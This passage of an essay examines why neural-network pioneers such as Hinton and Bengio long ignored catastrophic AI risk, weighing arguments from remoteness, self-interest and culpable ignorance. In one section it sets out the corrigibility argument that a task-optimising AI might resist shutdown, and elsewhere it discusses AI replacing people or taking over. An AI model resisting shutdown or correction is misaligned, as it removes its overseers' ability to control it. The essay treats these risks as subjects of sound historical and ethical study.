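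The answers of the most cited authors best support the argument from remoteness. Müller and Bostrom asked them to assume that a machine with the abilities of a typical professional would exist at some point, and to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity. On average they gave 8 per cent to "extremely bad", described in the questionnaire as existential catastrophe, and another 13 per cent to "on balance bad". A few very high answers could have raised these averages, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. Even so, these eminent researchers thought human-level AI was nearly four decades off and, when asked, gave it a substantial chance of going badly. They seem to have regarded the danger as a problem for later, or would have if they had thought about it earlier.

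### From weak networks to a distant date

Hinton called the worry silly because the networks of the time were so weak, but judging how far off human-level AI was also requires knowing how fast they were improving. A rough calculation, which is an illustration and not from the literature, shows how uncertain that rate was.

NETtalk had about 18,000 weights in 1987. LeNet-5, a digit-reading network that LeCun and his co-workers described in 1998, had about 60,000, and AlexNet had about 60 million in 2012. A human brain has very roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its neurons. If the number of weights keeps growing by the same percentage each year, the number of years before it equals the number of synapses is

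*T* × log(*B* ÷ *N*₂) ÷ log(*N*₂ ÷ *N*₁)

where *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of weights in an earlier and a later network, *T* is the number of years between them, and *B* is the number of synapses. Between NETtalk and LeNet-5, the number of weights grew 3.3-fold in 11 years. A brain has about 1.7 billion times as many synapses as LeNet-5 had weights, so the wait is 11 × 9.22 ÷ 0.523, or about 194 years.

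| Networks compared | Growth per year | Years still to wait | Year of a brain-sized network |
|---|---|---|---|
| NETtalk (1987) and LeNet-5 (1998) | 12 per cent | 194 | 2192 |
| NETtalk (1987) and AlexNet (2012) | 38 per cent | 44 | 2056 |
| LeNet-5 (1998) and AlexNet (2012) | 64 per cent | 29 | 2041 |

Someone who did this calculation in 1998 would have estimated that a brain-sized network was nearly two centuries away, and could reasonably have left the matter to later generations. At the end of 2012 the same calculation, still starting from NETtalk, gave 44 years, because a single new network had brought the estimated date forward by more than 130 years.

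The calculation ignores training data, computing speed and learning methods, and a brain-sized network that nobody could train would be useless. A weight is a single number and may not be equivalent to a synapse, which is a living structure that changes in several ways. LeNet-5 applied the same weights at many places in an image, so counting its weights understates its size. Its designers also wanted it only to read digits, which did not require a larger network. Using a different network as the example would have given a different date. A network much smaller than the brain might match people at many kinds of work. Nobody can tell from the number of connections whether a machine will have aims that people cannot correct.

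A published argument also challenged the inference that human-level AI was remote because current machines were weak. In 1962, Good had proposed a sequence from lizard to baby to baby Newton in which the last step was the easiest. His steps were only guesses, but if he was right, machines could remain far below human level for decades and then reach it quickly. A researcher who judged the danger by what current networks could do would have had little warning.

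### Whether a distant danger can wait

Even if human-level AI was 50 years away, people could put off working on the danger only if they would still have enough time to deal with it. If learning to control such a machine would take 30 years, they could wait 20. Before 2012 nobody knew how long it would take, which was a reason to start early.

The date of arrival was also uncertain, which a middle estimate does not show. The most cited authors gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2050, but also a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2024, only 11 years after the poll. A researcher with those expectations could honestly call human-level AI remote and still think there was a one in ten chance that 30 years of safety work would have to be done in 11.

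Good wanted a slow transition, which shows that he saw some value in lead time. He also thought early speculation was useful. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he predicted that the machine would not be on the drawing board until many people had "talked big" and others had "built small". He did not call for safety research to begin at once. But the remedy he had proposed in 1959, giving the machines the aim of serving people, would work only if somebody knew how to do that before the machines began designing their successors.

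The best reply is that early work on an unknown design may be wasted, which was Legg's objection in 2011 to trying to solve the whole problem in advance. A researcher who set out to make future AI safe in 1975, when symbolic AI was dominant, would probably have studied how to search a program's rules for dangerous ones. Most of her results would have been useless for a deep network, which has millions of weights and no list of rules to search. Connectionists could not have told her with confidence that the first human-level machine would be a network, since most of their colleagues thought it wouldn't be.

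But some parts of the problem don't depend on a system's design. Wiener's bottle factory example requires only a machine that pursues a stated purpose. David Krueger, who began studying deep learning in Montreal in 2013, gives another example in his memoir *Diary of a Doomer*, quoting a research agenda associated with the Future of Life Institute's first open letter. The agenda pointed out that a system choosing the best actions for completing a task would naturally avoid anything that prevented it from continuing, so it might resist being shut down. It called systems without that tendency "corrigible." This reasoning applies whether a system uses hand-written rules or learned weights, and somebody could have worked it out in 1975. But recognizing the problem without knowing the design did not mean people could solve it. Krueger also quotes a paper on how to build a corrigible system, which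 examined several proposals and concluded that the problem was still wide open.

The reply is also more convincing about research programmes than about discussion. *Parallel Distributed Processing* could have ended with a few paragraphs on catastrophic risk, which would have taken its editors an afternoon to write. And by 1989 the field was large enough for a few people to work on a danger half a century away.

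### Montreal after 2012

Krueger's memoir suggests that the field's lack of interest outlasted the ImageNet result. As an undergraduate at Reed College from 2007, he came to believe that creating AI would be the most important event in human history, but he didn't expect it in his lifetime. Machine learning seemed to him like glorified statistics. In 2009 a professor in Houston gave a five-minute introduction to deep learning and ended with the conventional wisdom that it didn't work.

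Late in 2012, Krueger watched Hinton's online course on neural networks. One demonstration showed a network writing text one character at a time. The text rambled, but the network made up plausible new words. In an afternoon, Krueger's estimate of the time until "Real AI" fell from at least a century to a couple of decades. He was alarmed and decided he had to join a deep learning group.

His reaction supports the argument from remoteness, because his concern became urgent when he stopped thinking AI was far away. But the argument doesn't easily explain why Hinton, who was giving the lectures and had seen the results first, took another ten years, by his own account, to become alarmed.

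At the University of Montreal, where Bengio was one of his supervisors, Krueger expected that the experts would have good reasons not to worry about extinction, would be looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or wouldn't really have thought about it. Most hadn't, though a few did look forward to the replacement. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. They seemed surprised that he had a view at all.

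A vague sense that human-level AI was remote may have kept Krueger's labmates from thinking about the danger at all, but Krueger doesn't describe them as having settled on a date for human-level AI and decided to wait.

Bengio's first objections also had little to do with dates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had brought AI risk into the newspapers, and Krueger recalls Bengio saying that people were worried because they "read too much science fiction". Bengio also argued that whales have bigger brains than people but aren't superintelligent. That argument disputes the idea that more brain means more intelligence, and its strength doesn't depend on when human-level AI arrives. An email discussion in the research group ran to 66 replies, including 11 from Bengio. In it, Krueger recommended Kruel's interviews, which he had found recently, though Schmidhuber's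 answers had been online since 2011.

According to Krueger, Bengio soon softened his position. He accepted that the concern was valid and that a few people should probably think about it, but he saw more pressing problems. Ng argued that the danger was remote by comparing fear of AI takeover to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Krueger wrote his memoir after a decade of arguing with colleagues, so he may remember their reasons as worse than they were. But if he has the order right, other people had to make Bengio discuss the danger before he said it could wait. He may have always assumed that it could wait, but that was not the first reason he gave.

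## Hindsight, self-interest and whether the silence was a fault

The most direct evidence of why connectionists did not worry about catastrophic risk comes from Hinton and Bengio, who both became alarmed in early 2023 and have often explained their earlier views since. These explanations are recollections, and because they bear on whether the two men did anything wrong, both have a reason to remember the past in a particular way.

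### Remembering a belief after giving it up

Knowing how something turned out can change what people remember expecting. In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow, such as a meeting with Mao Zedong. After the visits, they asked the students to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

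Hindsight bias ought to make Hinton remember more foresight than he had, but he claims very little. He is more likely to be wrong about his reasons. Someone explaining years later why he never thought about a danger will look for a sensible reason, such as having believed it was far off. In December 2024, in the Nobel Prize organisation's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he said he had always thought people could worry about superintelligence later. A year later he told the journalist Jany Hejuan Zhao that he "wasn't very aware of the risks", according to TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. These accounts are hard to reconcile for the same period, because he could only have put off worrying about a danger he had noticed. Both could be true of different decades, but he didn't give dates for either.

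These admissions are weaker evidence than they seem, because "I didn't think about it" is also a defence, and a much less damaging one than "I knew and kept quiet". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a historian is 70 per cent sure a researcher never thought about the danger. A researcher who never did would say so with probability 0.9, and one who did worry, and is now embarrassed by his silence, would make the same claim with probability 0.7. Hearing the claim should then raise the historian's confidence only to 75 per cent.

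Press coverage adds errors. Many reports describe Hinton as a scientist who left Google to tell the truth. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he called this "a great story" and a myth. He left because he was 75 and could no longer program well, and chose only the exact date so that he could talk about the risks. In November 2026 Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton* repeated the myth, and also credited him with formulating the concept of a neural network in the 1970s, some 30 years after McCulloch and Pitts. In May 2023 the BBC ran a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, which he denies ever saying.

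Documents from the time would be better evidence than researchers' later recollections. A letter to a friend could reveal a private worry. If a referee told an author to cut a paragraph about dangerous machines, the report would show that somebody had wanted to discuss the subject and met resistance. Grant applications could test what researchers now say about timing, because a professor who remembers thinking human-level AI was a century away may have promised a funding agency that it would arrive in 20 years. But he might have exaggerated to get the money, so the application would be better evidence of what he was willing to say than of what he believed.

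Interviews would be especially useful if the interviewer kept the tape or notes. The writer Robert Wright interviewed Hinton in 1983. In a book excerpt published by Fortune (2026), he remembers Hinton as an "ebullient advocate for a maverick AI research program" and doubts that even Hinton fully saw where the approach would lead. That is Wright's impression 43 years later, but a record from the time would show whether either of them mentioned danger.

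One of Hinton's stories can be only partly checked against a document. He told the University of Edinburgh that he had recently found the teletype printout from the network that drew capital letters in the early 1970s. The printout supports his claim that the network worked, but not his claim that his audience thought the work was pointless. In the same interview he repeated a story about James Lighthill's schooldays and warned that it was hearsay that somebody needed to check. He has given no such warning about his memories of his own beliefs, which are harder for anyone else to check.

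### Bengio's account

Bengio's *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023) is the fullest account by a leading connectionist of why he had not taken the danger seriously. He published it that August, a few months after changing his mind, so he had less time to forget than Hinton had by the time of his later interviews.

He says that for most of the years after he began research in 1986, he did not think about harmful uses of his work, because the results seemed so far from human abilities and the work was "only academic". He also thinks he paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI. This began to change about a decade before the essay, when industry took up deep learning and he started to think about its effects on society. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, also from 2023, he likewise says he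 had been interested in the topic for about a decade, which puts the start of his interest just after the ImageNet result.

The second period began when Bengio read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about keeping control of superhuman machines. He understood the argument intellectually but didn't take in what it meant for his own career. He still felt good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" about catastrophe. His reasons were that human-level AI was decades to centuries away, that society would benefit long before then, and that nobody could design safety mechanisms for machines of an unknown kind.

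When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by its abilities than reassured by its failures. He had spent over two years working on a way to improve deliberate reasoning in neural networks, the ability he thought they most lacked, and he realised that the remaining gap with human intelligence might close soon. He now estimated, with 90 per cent confidence, that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

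Bengio thinks the change was hard because it threatened his picture of himself. Most people want to believe their work does good, and this belief gives them the energy to continue. The thought that the work might be terribly destructive is painful, so they push it aside or turn to reassuring arguments. That August he told TIME that it was like believing you had acted well all your life and then hearing you had been building a bomb.

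### The argument from self-interest

Bengio's explanation can be applied to the whole field:

1. Connectionists had built their careers and their self-respect on the belief that their research was good for the world.
2. Accepting that it might end in catastrophe would have threatened that belief.
3. People tend to avoid such conclusions by not thinking about them or by accepting weak arguments against them.
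4. Connectionists were therefore less likely to recognise the danger than people with nothing at stake, and so less likely to mention it.

The self-deceived researcher in this argument sincerely thinks there is little to worry about, whereas a liar believes in the danger and denies it. Self-deception is hard to tell apart from honest disbelief because both researchers would sincerely say the same thing, but they reached their view differently. An honest disbeliever would apply the same standard to an argument about anyone's work. A self-deceived one accepts "it's decades away" at once when the work is his own, but would ask how anyone could be sure if a chemical company said the same about a leak.

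Arguing both that a danger is remote and that the dangerous thing would be useful can be a bad sign. Hinton told One Decision that he and others once wrote to Britain's defence ministry calling for regulation of autonomous weapons. He remembers that the first half of the reply said the weapons were far in the future and it would be premature to do anything, while the second half said they could be very useful, so perhaps the government wouldn't want to regulate them. Both points could be correct, but an official who wants the weapons has a reason not to examine closely whether they are far off.

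Hinton has also described a more familiar kind of self-interest. His boss at Google offered to let him stay, do safety research and say what he liked. He declined because he thought that anyone who takes a company's money will inevitably censor himself. A researcher who does this believes in the danger but holds back from talking about it. Hinton made a harsher accusation in a November 2026 interview with The Guardian. According to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, he said that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman understand the risks, don't care and would "rather have the money". He presented this as his belief, and the article gives no evidence of what the three men privately think.

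### Self-interest without money

Money is a poor explanation for the silence before 2012. A connectionist in 1975 was lucky to have a job, and Hinton's later backers, such as CIFAR, had no product to protect. Bengio's version of the self-interest argument is more convincing because it is about self-respect. A student with no money can be as attached to his ideas as a rich professor, perhaps more if he has given up an easier career for them.

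But people have a motive to ignore a threat only if they can see one. Bengio says that the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that it was hard to feel threatened by them. If networks seemed that way in 2019, they must have seemed even less threatening in 1990, when they could read a postcode only some of the time. The period in which he describes ignoring the risk also came after he had read Russell, and he says that before 2012 he did not think about the matter. His essay is therefore good evidence that self-interest delayed one leading connectionist's concern between 2019 and 2022, but much weaker evidence that it caused the earlier silence.

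Self-interest also fails to predict who spoke. Shane Legg warned of extinction in 2011, a year after co-founding DeepMind, when he had a company to lose. Schmidhuber was as devoted to his research as anyone, yet he wrote openly about machines replacing people. He may have protected his self-respect instead by treating the replacement as a natural step in evolution. Bengio himself changed his mind when he had the most at stake, with a famous career behind him and a promising project under way. A few months of using ChatGPT were enough to overcome any bias self-interest had caused.

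Almost anyone's opinion can also be put down to self-interest. People who warn of catastrophe may enjoy the attention or the feeling of being on the right side, and Bengio includes himself when he asks people with strong views to examine their motives. But having a motive for a belief doesn't make it false. A connectionist who believed in 1990 that human-level AI was at least 20 years away was right, even if he found the belief convenient.

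### Culpable ignorance

Whether the silence was a fault depends on what connectionists knew and what they ought to have known. The philosopher Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) examines cases in which people don't know something because they wrongly failed to find it out. In one of her examples, a doctor gives a premature baby a high concentration of oxygen, which damages its eyes. He means well and doesn't know about the risk, but would have if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. Philosophers disagree about whether such a doctor is to blame for the injury or only for neglecting his reading.

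Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have defended a stricter condition. On their view, the doctor is to blame for not reading only if he knew he ought to read, or was at fault for not knowing it. Blame must trace back to something a person did knowing it was wrong. Few connectionists would be to blame by this standard. Bengio writes that it "never even crossed my mind" to question whether some knowledge could be dangerous, and a person can't knowingly neglect a question that has never occurred to him.

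The strict condition seems to excuse too much. A driver who pulls out without looking is at fault even if he never thought to look, because drivers are supposed to look. Were researchers likewise supposed to consider the dangers of their work? After Hiroshima, physicists argued in public about their responsibility for what they had made, so an educated researcher in any later decade had met the general question of scientists' responsibility. It is less clear that someone building a machine to recognise letters should have applied that question to his own work.

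The doctor's journal also reported a known injury, whereas Wiener and Good had only arguments, which others disputed. Reading them would have shown a connectionist only that the danger was possible. Bengio discusses what scientists should do about a mere possibility, quoting Leo Szilard's recollection of 1939, when the physicist Enrico Fermi saw a 10 per cent possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi thought the conservative thing was to play this down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Fermi's kind of caution suits decisions about what to claim, and Szilard's suits decisions about what to do. A connectionist could therefore have been right not to announce a danger he couldn't demonstrate, but wrong to do nothing about it.

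### Three researchers

Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply appeared in *Science* four months apart in 1960, and a perceptron researcher could have read both in an hour. If he did and sided with Samuel, he may have been mistaken, but he knew the argument. If he read neither, he missed an argument about a distant prospect while building a machine that could barely tell shapes apart. He could have written to *Science* himself, or stopped advertising his machine's freedom from human control. Failing to do so was a small fault at most, because the machine endangered nobody and there were decades left to raise the subject.

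The student of 1975 had a harder time finding out about the warnings, which were 10 or 15 years old. A student reads what his supervisor recommends, and Hinton's supervisor, Longuet-Higgins, recommended very little. He had a saying, "reading rots the mind", and taught Hinton to solve a problem first and look up other people's solutions afterwards. Hinton told the University of Edinburgh that this suited him, although it had a drawback. He once proved that the perceptron rule also works for units with more than two states, and wrote a paper about it. When people pointed out that papers need references, he looked for some and found the proof in a standard book by Nils Nilsson. A student who read so little in his own subject could easily have missed a few sentences by Good about the end of the human race.

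Hinton was close to the subject, since he was a student at Edinburgh when Michie published his poll about machine takeover from there in 1973. But he was only a student, and his audience saw no point in his networks, so he had no influence over what anyone did with them. The people with a duty to pursue the question in the early 1970s were those who had already discussed it, such as Michie and the others at Villa Serbelloni.

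By 2010 the head of a laboratory could find Good's paper, Legg's thesis and the AAAI panel's report with a few minutes of searching. He also had better reasons to search. In 2009 Hinton's students George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed had shown that, at the first stage of speech recognition, a neural network could beat methods that engineers had worked on for many years. The improvement was slight, but Hinton says it made a big impact on the field. A laboratory head could also have acted, by giving one student the problem or inviting Legg to a workshop. Hinton had just advised a thousand people at a conference on which processors to buy, so he could have found an audience for a few remarks about danger.

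However, the most authoritative document he would have found was the AAAI report, and the panel's scepticism about loss of control could have reassured a conscientious reader. Even so, acting on the panel's call for more research would have required little from a laboratory. The case for culpable ignorance is therefore strongest in 2010, but the fault was in not looking into the question rather than in missing the conclusion Hinton and Bengio reached in 2023.

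Hinton was a student in 1975, when being young and powerless excused him, but he later ran a laboratory and had 35 years to come across the question of catastrophic risk. He seems to accept some of this. When One Decision asked which decision he most regretted, he answered that he should have realised much sooner what the eventual dangers would be. Bengio calls himself "wrong and short-sighted". Neither has said he knew at the time that he ought to be looking for such dangers.

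### Guilt and regret

On 8 December 2025, Zhao asked Hinton whether he regretted pushing humanity into such a dangerous situation. *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* (Sun, 2025) reports that Hinton feels no guilty regret, by which he meant regret for something you knew was wrong when you did it. He had expected AI to be mainly good, in areas such as health care and education, and said he would do the same again if he knew only what he knew then. He does feel some regret in hindsight, because AI is advancing faster than he expected and people may not have time to learn how to coexist with it.

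The distinction leaves out culpable ignorance. The doctor in Smith's example didn't know he was doing wrong, so he has no guilty regret in Hinton's sense. Yet he is more to blame than a doctor who had read every journal and was unlucky. Hinton says he would do the same again "with the same knowledge", but that leaves open whether he should have known more.

He has kept to this position in 2026 but sounds gloomier. In January he told the BBC that it made him "very sad" to have put his life into something that is now extremely dangerous and that people don't take seriously enough. The Indian Express' *‘They will wipe us out’* ran under a headline about his regret for his life's work, but the article reports that he does not regret his role and would make the same decisions again. In November he told The Guardian that "it might be that we would have been better off never developing it". *AI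 ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton* (Booth, 2026) reports that he also expected a large-scale incident that year or the next, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems.

These statements are consistent. A decision can be reasonable given what a person knew and still turn out badly, and in November he was talking about what "we" had developed, not about his own choices. He now says, in a documentary quoted by Știrile ProTV, that his reputation makes him a spokesman and that he has a duty to use it. Bengio has also continued to warn, most recently in the September 2026 paper he wrote with Hinton and others.

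### A delay of a week or two

Hinton's other reason for not feeling very guilty is that he made little difference. He told Zhao that progress would have been much slower without Newton or Einstein, but that without him "things might have been delayed a week or two". He had been less comfortable with this argument in 2023. Fortune (2023) quotes him as consoling himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work.

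A rough calculation can test his estimate. Suppose that *N* equally productive researchers take 40 years to reach some result, and that only their total effort matters. If one of them had never entered the field, the others would need 40 × *N* ÷ (*N* − 1) years, which is a delay of

40 ÷ (*N* − 1) years

The delay is about two weeks if the field had 1,000 researchers, and about five days if it had the 3,000 or so connectionists that Rappa and Debackere counted in the late 1980s. But in the same interview Hinton said that 20 or 40 years ago perhaps a hundred people in the world were working on ideas like his, which would make the delay about 21 weeks. He was also not an average member of the field, and if he and the students he trained did 5 per cent of the work, the delay is about two years.

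The calculation may also overstate his importance. Several people discovered forms of backpropagation independently, so others would probably have filled some of the gaps he left. If deep learning had to wait for fast processors and large collections of labelled photographs, removing any one researcher from the 1980s might have changed nothing. "A week or two" is possible, but it is at the low end and hard to reconcile with his own account of how few people were involved.

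Even if the figure is right, it concerns only the effect of doing the research. Others could have done Hinton's research because they were working on similar ideas. But hardly any connectionists were giving warnings, so a warning from him in 1990 would not have duplicated anyone else's. He could also have both published his results and said what worried him about them.

Unlike the effect of staying out of the field, the effect of a warning does not depend on how soon somebody else would have trained the same networks. If Hinton had remained a carpenter, his job for a while before his doctorate, neural network research would have lost one person. If he had instead joined the field and persuaded five colleagues to spend a tenth of their time on how to control learning machines, they would have done a combined ten years of work on the problem between 1990 and 2010. They might have wasted that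 time on the wrong kind of machine, or they might have laughed at him and changed nothing. A vivid warning might even have made armies interested in the technology.
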